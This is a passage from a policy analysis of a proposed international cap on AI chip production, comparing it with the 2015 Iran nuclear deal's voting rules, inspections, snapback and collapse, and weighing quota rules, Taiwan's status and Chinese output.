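The consensus rule gives the producers some protection, because there is no production limit unless both members agree. South Korea could hope that Washington would refuse a bad one. But the United States competes with South Korea in memory chips and wants to take over part of Taiwan's production, so neither could rely on it as a defender.

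Scher and colleagues model the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the two are built quite differently. The Board has 35 members, and the agency's statute reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of nuclear materials. Iran had a seat on the Joint Commission that supervised the 2015 deal, and the Commission normally decided by consensus. Taiwan and South Korea would have less say over a cap on their chips than Iran had over the limits on its uranium.

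If every producer had a veto, the Council would probably never adopt a cap. Commodity agreements offer a compromise. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave exporting countries 1,000 votes as a group and importing countries another 1,000, and export quotas needed a majority in both groups. A chip council could use a similar rule for production limits alone and leave urgent decisions about training to Washington and Beijing.

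### What China makes

Chinese chipmakers already supply most of the AI hardware China buys. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market in 2026. TrendForce expects the share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers to fall from 34 to 21 percent in a year.

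Those are shares of one market, and they don't measure how many chips China makes. Huawei does not publish its output. Press reports in September 2025 said it planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, roughly double the year before. Each has about 80% of an H100's computing performance, so the plan amounts to a little under 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the illustrative defect rate used earlier, TSMC could make that many H100s in a year from about 1,400 wafers a month.

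SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints Huawei's processors. It cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it repeats steps on older ones, which raises costs and causes more defects. By industry estimates, SMIC had about 5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, against about 70 percent for TSMC. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, had a similarly small share of its market and was still trying to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. These estimates are a year old, and Chinese output has been growing fast, so they probably understate China's position in late 2026.

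### A cap without China

If the United States and its allies limited their own output and China did not, China's share of the world's AI chips would rise even if its factories grew no faster than before. Suppose China makes 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and increases its output by half each year, while allied output would otherwise grow by 40 percent a year:

| After five years | Allied output | Chinese output | China's share |
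|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap (year 0) | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| No cap | 511 | 38 | 7% |
| Allied output frozen | 95 | 38 | 29% |

China makes the same number of chips with or without the freeze, so the freeze slows only everyone else. Scher and colleagues made a similar point about AI development in 2025, estimating that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

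Chinese output would probably also grow faster under such a cap. Higher prices abroad would give Huawei a reason to export. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would lose orders from TSMC and Samsung, so they would have more reason to sell to Chinese fabs. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would push Japan and the Netherlands to align their export controls more closely with American ones. The Korea Times reports that the Senate's annual defense bill now includes it, which makes it more likely to become law.

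The cap would eventually hurt the allied companies too. If buyers' own elasticity is 0.5 and outsiders raise output by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the earlier formula gives the capped producers an elasticity of about 0.6 when China has 5 percent of the market and 1.1 when it has 29 percent. Holding back output raises their revenue only when that elasticity is below 1, so higher prices would stop compensating TSMC and SK Hynix within about five years.

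A cap on allied output would still take some computing power away from China, because there would be fewer chips to smuggle or rent. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. The top of that range is about twice Huawei's planned output for 2026. In November President Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third time he had authorized such action in 2026, according to Business Today. If equipment controls held and the cap lasted only two or three years, the leakage might be small, but MIRI's researchers have a much longer halt in mind.

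### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed limiting its own chip output, but Washington wants to limit China's supply. During the September summit, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States had refused to discuss any national security export controls. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

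Beijing says it wants AI to remain under human control, and Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks. Xi has also been promoting Chinese AI abroad. Hsiao reported that in September he proposed a China-led network of open-source AI for developing countries at a summit in New Delhi. China does limit purchases of one chip, Nvidia's H200, but only to help its own industry. It lets a small number of companies buy the chip, up to a set amount.

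Their agreements so far cover how governments use AI and warn each other about it. In Shenzhen they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They had agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

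China is the only chipmaking country in a position like Iran's. It is already under American export controls, so Washington could offer to lift them in return for a cap on its chip industry, and American companies would gain sales. According to former Biden administration officials, Chinese negotiators in Geneva in May 2024 tied progress on AI safety to the removal of those controls.

But this relief would work against the cap. Iran could sell more oil without enriching more uranium, whereas lifting chip controls would give China more computing power. Washington could allow chip sales only within China's quota, but that would make the offer less attractive. The offer's value also seems to be falling. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted by The Korea Times, thinks China has become more confident that it can supply itself, and Greer said the controls did not come up in the September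 talks on AI safety.

### Dividing the quota

Any worldwide cap would need a rule for dividing it among producers. Suppose governments freeze world output of AI logic chips at its 2026 level, counted as 100 units of computing performance, when producers had planned to double it by 2028. The figures below are invented but roughly follow the industry's pattern. One rule divides the cap in proportion to each producer's past output. The other cuts every producer's planned capacity by the same percentage, here 50 percent.

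| Producer | Output in 2026 | Planned for 2028 | Quota from past output | Quota after equal cuts to plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 88 | 130 | 88 | 65 |
| United States | 5 | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| South Korea | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 5 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Taiwan would insist on caps based on past output, since equal cuts to planned capacity would reduce its current production by 26 percent. The other three would object. Under caps based on past output, the United States would lose almost 88 percent of its planned capacity, including fabs it had pressed TSMC to build, and China would be locked into a small share of a technology it regards as essential. Under equal cuts, American output would quadruple and Chinese output would double while the world total stayed the same. The Council's two founding members would therefore both prefer equal cuts, and they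 could adopt them without Taiwan's consent.

TSMC would mind the cuts less than Taiwan would. If it made three-quarters of the American chips and all the Taiwanese ones, equal cuts would reduce its total output by about 13 percent. A quota for each company, instead of each country, would let TSMC decide where to make its share, and Taiwan's government would lose control over how much production stayed on the island.

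Taiwan would want quotas for logic chips based on past output. South Korea would want the same for memory chips, where its position is like Taiwan's in logic, but it would want logic quotas based on plans. Japan would object to basing logic quotas on past output, because its new chipmaker, Rapidus, does not plan to begin mass production until 2027.

Equal cuts to plans would also reward exaggeration. If China announced plans for 40 units instead of 20, its quota would rise from 10 to about 18, and Taiwan's would fall from 65 to 59. OPEC, the oil producers' group, may have had this problem in the 1980s, when several members reported sudden large increases in their oil reserves while the group was considering reserves as a basis for quotas. Past output is easier to check than plans, using sales and customs records, though less so for Huawei.

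Negotiators could also bargain over shares instead of using formulas. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States accepted equal limits on battleship tonnage, and Japan accepted a limit 60 percent as large after asking for 70. The parties scrapped dozens of large ships. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. China would probably resent a small fixed share of chips too.

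### Taiwan's status

Most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, and China keeps it out of most treaties and international organizations. Under the MIRI draft, countries outside the agreement would normally be refused chips and chipmaking equipment, and only parties could own chip factories. Without a special arrangement, Taiwan's fabs, the world's most important for AI chips, would immediately be illegal.

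Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. The government in Taipei signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations, so their description of Taiwan as following the treaty without having signed it is not quite right. Beijing joined in 1992 and considers Taipei's ratification void, but the United States still treats Taiwan as bound by the treaty.

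In 1971 the IAEA, the United States and Taiwan agreed that the agency would inspect nuclear material and equipment that Taiwan received through its cooperation with the United States. Later that year the IAEA recognized Beijing as the only representative of China, and Taipei lost its membership. The inspections continued, and the agency reports on them under the heading "Taiwan, China". Washington ended formal relations with Taipei in 1979, but they still make agreements through nominally private offices.

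Nuclear inspections in Taiwan have lasted because the United States supplied the fuel and could insist on them, and because Beijing did not want Taiwan to have a nuclear bomb. Something similar could work for chips. Washington already has great influence over the machines in TSMC's fabs, and inspectors could track accelerators from those fabs without anyone settling whether Taiwan is a state. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept both routine and short-notice inspections.

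A production limit is harder to fit into this model. The IAEA checks what Taiwan does with its nuclear material but does not decide how much electricity Taiwan may generate. Under the draft, China would help decide how many chips Taiwan could make and which machines it could buy. China already has some leverage, because it supplies almost all of the gallium and germanium that chipmakers need, and its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. The Council would also give China a legal veto. Beijing might also claim Taiwan's quota as part of its own. In the example above, that would give China 93 of the 100 units under the past-output rule.

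International fisheries offer a better model for quotas. Taiwan belongs to the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission as a "fishing entity" called Chinese Taipei. It has agreed to be bound by the commission's rules and takes part in its decisions alongside China. The commission limits how much bigeye tuna each of their longline fleets may catch. Similar status as a "chipmaking entity", with a vote on production limits, would give Taipei more protection than the nuclear arrangement. But Beijing would be more likely to resist it, because chips matter far more to both sides than tuna.

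### What Pax Silica requires

Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing AI supply chains, includes Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, but its commitments favour expansion over a cap. The founding declaration calls for coordinated investment in infrastructure and joint ventures, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). In June 2026, 35 countries signed a further declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, said then that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

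The United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, went further on 15 November with the San Francisco Declaration. It commits them to stronger safeguards against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protecting the ports, power supplies and networks the industry relies on. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which includes the text, lists five proposed working groups, on subjects such as supply chain cooperation and the adoption of AI in key sectors. The signatories also want to diversify supply chains to reduce excessive dependence. In practice that means building fabs in more countries, which would make a production cap harder to negotiate and monitor.

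Parts of the agreement could still help. A working group that shares information about supply chains could collect the output figures that any quota would need, and common rules against smuggling would reduce leakage to China. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within about a week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Dutch membership would matter most, because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips.

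Taiwan is not a member of Pax Silica, though American officials have hinted that it may join. China is not a member either, and its foreign ministry responded to the November declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, in VOA's paraphrase. If the members agreed on a cap among themselves, China would have little reason to accept a quota it had no part in setting.

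## Inspection, breach and withdrawal: what holds each cap in place

Once governments had divided the quotas, each would want to know whether the others were keeping to theirs and what it could do if they were not. Under the Iran deal, IAEA inspectors monitored Iran's compliance, and the other parties could restore UN sanctions if it cheated. Neither arrangement protected Iran when the United States broke its commitments, and a chipmaking country would worry about being left in the same position.

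### Inspectors in Iran

Iran accepted close monitoring because the other parties distrusted it. IAEA inspectors put electronic seals on its equipment and used instruments that measured the enrichment of the gas while the plant was running. If the IAEA wanted to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, the two had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide, by a vote of at least five of its eight members, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the EU held five of the votes, so they could overrule Iran even if Russia and China took its side.

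The Council in the MIRI draft could not overrule either of its founding members in this way. Beijing could presumably block a request to inspect a suspicious fab in China, and Washington could do the same for one in Arizona.

Iran also had few commercial secrets to lose. Its IR-1 centrifuge descended from a Dutch design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied in the 1970s while working for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco.

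### Commercial enrichment plants in allied countries

Urenco is a better comparison for TSMC. It has British, Dutch and German owners, competes for customers and guards its centrifuge designs. Urenco runs plants in Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst*. Japan has its own commercial plant at Rokkasho. The Australian Parliament's *Report 106* lists Rokkasho and Urenco's German plant at Gronau as operating under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection.

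At first, inspectors and operators could not agree on access to enrichment plants. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that Urenco refused to let inspectors into its plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands. From outside, they could not tell whether anyone was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disagreements delayed a standard approach to inspection for more than a decade.

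Six countries with centrifuge technology met with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, in November 1980 (Menzel, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, 1984). They were the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Australia and the United States. The first three, the Urenco partners, had trouble agreeing among themselves. Walker found in government documents that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own arrangement with the IAEA for Almelo.

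The Hexapartite Safeguards Project concluded on 4 February 1983. Inspectors would enter the centrifuge halls without warning a limited number of times a year and do the rest of their work outside. For the checks inside, *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* calls for an instrument that shows only whether the gas in a pipe is enriched to less than 20 percent, so the inspectors learn almost nothing about how the machines work.

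*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how this worked a quarter of a century later. Inspectors made between 4 and 14 unannounced visits a year and usually got into the hall within two hours of asking. They compared the pipes with reference photographs, looking for changes that would let the plant make highly enriched uranium. Because the photographs were sensitive, they stayed at the plant in a container that both the IAEA and the national authorities had sealed. Inspectors could wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium, but operators rarely allowed cameras in the halls. Inspectors did not need to see the rotors and bearings, which operators kept inside casings.

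Outside the halls, inspectors weighed cylinders of gas and checked them against the company's records. A full annual inventory could take ten inspectors five working days. The inspectors aimed to detect the loss of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month, and of 75 kg in less enriched uranium within a year.

None of these plants has a cap like Iran's. Gronau can do more than 3 million units of separative work a year, over 600 times the capacity Iran could keep at Natanz. At that rate it could do the enrichment work for one bomb in about 16 hours. Its engineers would first have to rearrange the pipes, which would take much longer, and inspectors would probably notice. Other governments accept this because they trust Germany not to try, and because an attempt would carry a high risk of discovery.

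Taiwan could therefore ask for the same treatment as Germany and Japan, which are inspected but face no production limit. Supporters of a chip cap can reply that an enrichment plant turning to bomb material has to enrich uranium past 20 percent, which instruments can detect. A fab making accelerators is doing its ordinary work, so inspectors there would have no comparable test. They would have to trace every accelerator to its owner and keep checking how it was used, and anyone who doubts that this is possible has a reason to limit the number made.

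The enrichment plants give more reason to think that inspectors could verify a limit if governments agreed on one. Durst and colleagues say that inspectors must be able to walk the length of the centrifuge halls to confirm a plant's size and capacity. They can do that without learning how the centrifuges work, so they could probably count a fab's machines too.

### Inspectors in a chip fab

TSMC's main secrets are its manufacturing recipes, its yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) and its customers' designs. Nvidia and AMD both use its fabs, and neither would want an inspector to reveal details of its next product. To check a quota of working logic chips at the fab, an inspector would need the yields, which Samsung and Intel would like to know. Counting accelerators after packaging and final testing would mostly avoid the need for yield data, because the defective ones have already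 been discarded. A quota in wafers would be even easier to check, since TSMC already publishes how many it ships each quarter.

The IAEA's agreement with the United Kingdom requires it to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets", but chip companies would still worry about which governments the inspectors came from. Countries can refuse individual IAEA inspectors. Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which ruled out Americans. If Taiwan used the same rule, it could choose from only about a dozen countries. Taiwan would be more likely to accept inspectors from most countries and refuse Chinese ones, but China would be unlikely to rely on American inspectors to count Taiwan's chips. South Korea might also distrust American inspectors in Samsung's memory fabs, since the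 American company Micron is a rival.

Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly set these difficulties aside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for secret data centers, because so few companies make chips. They also warn that most of the methods they review need years of research, and suggest that physical access can often substitute until those methods are ready. That would suit governments in a hurry, but the earliest version of a chip cap would then be the most intrusive for the fabs.

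*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two include production caps and three include fab inspections, but none includes both. However, both proposals with caps would track chips from production, which the comparison lists separately from inspections.

They conclude that monitoring new chips is feasible today because production is so concentrated. In their view, a fab for leading AI chips would be too large and complicated to build in secret, and in the worst case governments could halt production wherever inspectors lost track of it. They expect monitoring to become less feasible if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer or simpler chips. They assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, the kinds that delayed agreement at Almelo. Koopmanschap also worked on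 the "Compute Pause Button" proposal, so this favorable judgment comes from someone who already supports controls.

Existing chips, which a production cap would not cover, are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which it could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

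Inspectors also have to be present all the time. At the illustrative defect rate used earlier, a line processing 1,000 wafers a month would make about 28,000 H100s for each month they were absent. Together, those chips could reach MIRI's proposed training limit in about ten hours. Inspectors who returned could recount the machines, but they would have to rely on the company's own records to trace the missing chips.

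### How snapback worked

The Iran deal's parties wanted a penalty that Russia and China could not block. The procedure that E3/EU+3 and Iran agreed on had five steps:

1. A party that thought another was breaking the deal complained to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. If the complaint was still open, foreign ministers had another 15 days. Either side could also ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion, alongside the ministers' talks or in place of them.
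3. The Commission had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining party was still dissatisfied and thought the breach significant, it could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the UN Security Council, or both.
5. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If it did not, the old UN sanctions came back.

The whole process took about 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. The last vote was cleverly worded so that the Council had to vote for relief, which the United States, Britain or France could veto, whereas it ordinarily has to vote for sanctions, which Russia or China can veto. Companies had some protection because the restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts they had already signed.

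Iran could make complaints too, but it had much less to threaten at the end of the process, because it could only stop keeping its own commitments. The US administration promised not to restore its sanctions, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", but the deal set no penalty for breaking that promise. The deal's text includes Iran's statement that it would treat new or restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments in whole or in part.

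### How the deal came apart

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. The IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the enrichment limits. The United States did not use snapback, since it could restore its own sanctions on its own authority. It also threatened foreign companies that kept trading with Iran. The EU kept its sanctions lifted, but the French oil company Total and other large European firms left because they could not risk losing the American market. Iran had received about two and a half years of sanctions relief in return for limits meant to last 10 to 15 years.

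Iran waited a year before it responded. In July 2019 it exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium and then enriched beyond 3.67 percent. That autumn it began to accumulate enriched uranium from newer centrifuges and restarted enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020, days after an American strike killed General Qassem Soleimani, it said it would no longer observe any limit on its number of centrifuges. It reached 20 percent enrichment in January 2021, then ended the extra monitoring it had accepted in 2015, and reached 60 percent in April 2021.

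In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, arguing that the UN resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected this argument because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany had stayed, and they triggered snapback in August 2025, after Iran had stopped cooperating with inspectors. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four votes, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. Russia and China called the move invalid. Snapback worked as its designers intended, but it came seven years after the deal began to fail and worked only against Iran, which had received the relief.

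Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in a 12-day war in June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA had been inspecting Iranian sites almost daily until then. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed plants, and they cannot say where its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent is, or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Together these are about 45 times the stockpile the 2015 deal allowed. The 60 percent material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's planning figure if Iran enriched it a little further.

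### The war of 2026 and the stalled talks

American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and began a second, longer war. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. As under the 2015 deal, a US president could reverse the relief alone.

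The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the memorandum soon collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Since then Iran has tried to close the strait and the United States has blockaded Iranian ports. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

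In November the uranium stockpile was the main obstacle to a new agreement. Hindustan Times, relaying Al Arabiya, reported that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to negotiate over the 60 percent uranium but refused to send it abroad. He pointed out that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement, and asked what use another agreement would be if the other side broke it within two months. On 12 November Trump suggested he did not need a deal.

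The inspections themselves are now in dispute. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the agency see. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. American and Israeli strikes followed critical IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, though that does not show that the findings caused the strikes. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack.

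Mediators from Qatar and Pakistan are still carrying messages. *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials in early December to make sure both countries were telling Tehran the same thing. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was still ready to talk, although those who claimed to favor dialogue had attacked it three times.

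### Why a chipmaker would doubt the promise

Iran's leaders knew in 2015 that a later US president could withdraw the sanctions relief. They could sign anyway because Iran would be able to reverse most of its concessions quickly. Its surplus centrifuges were in storage at Natanz. After the United States withdrew the relief, Iran announced in May 2019 that it would start dropping its commitments, and it exceeded its limit on enriched uranium stocks about eight weeks later.

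Whether a chipmaker would have the same insurance depends on how it meets its quota. If it runs its existing fabs below capacity, it can return to full output within months, and its government can threaten to allow that if the payments stop. If it forgoes new fabs, it would have to build them first. TSMC expects its newest fab in Tainan to reach volume production about a year and a half after the announcement, but its first Arizona fab took from 2020 until late 2024. Building a fab after a long freeze would probably take longer, because ASML and the other toolmakers would have shrunk too.

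The loss could be larger than the compensation. Take the earlier example of a five-year freeze at TSMC's 2026 output, where the company would otherwise have grown by 10 percent a year and governments pay it $177 billion for the profit it forgoes. Suppose the payers then walk away, and TSMC needs three years to build the fabs it skipped. The profit it misses in each of those years is its 2026 profit of $103 billion multiplied by the growth it lost:

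$103 billion × [(1.1⁶ − 1) + (1.1⁷ − 1) + (1.1⁸ − 1)] ≈ $295 billion

This is a rough upper estimate, because chip prices would stay high while everyone rebuilt and some fabs would open before the three years were up. But if Taipei saw even a one-in-four chance of such an ending, it could reasonably ask for another $74 billion in advance.

A cap that leaves capacity idle protects the producers because they can restart it quickly, but this also means the rest of the world gets little warning if one of them withdraws. A cap on new fabs gives much more warning but leaves the producers without that protection. Iran's negotiators faced a mild form of this choice when they agreed to store the surplus centrifuges.

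Snapback has no direct counterpart in a chip cap, because it restores what existed before a deal. For Iran that was sanctions. For Taiwan, South Korea and Japan it would be normal trade and unlimited chip production, which would not punish a producer that broke its quota. Governments would have to create a penalty in advance, using tariffs or equipment controls, and keep it ready for decades against allies. They would also struggle to undo a breach. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 to get under its limit, but a company that sold too many accelerators could hardly recover them from data centers around the world. Subtracting the excess from its next quota would be more practical.

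The reversed vote is easier to copy, and it could protect the producers. Payers could put several years of compensation into a fund that kept paying unless the Council voted to stop it. Or a producer could complain that the money had not arrived, and its quota would lapse after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep it. The second option would give South Korea a real remedy, but it would also make the cap fragile, because the United States or China could end it by stopping payment and vetoing the resolution to keep it.

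The US government is the most likely enforcer of any chip cap, through its influence over chipmaking equipment, but it is also one of the governments most likely to withdraw. The biggest AI developers are American, and a new president could decide that those companies needed more chips. The 2015 Iran deal was only a political commitment, so a chip treaty with the Senate's consent would be somewhat firmer. But George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, even though the Senate had approved both.

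The MIRI draft would require a country that leaves the agreement to give up chipmaking equipment. The United States could probably force South Korea to comply, but nobody could force the United States. Seoul and Taipei would therefore want their limits to end the day Washington left. With that clause, their risk would be smaller than Iran's. They would still have forgone years of growth, but they would not be keeping to a deal that the United States had left, as Iran did for a year after May 2018.
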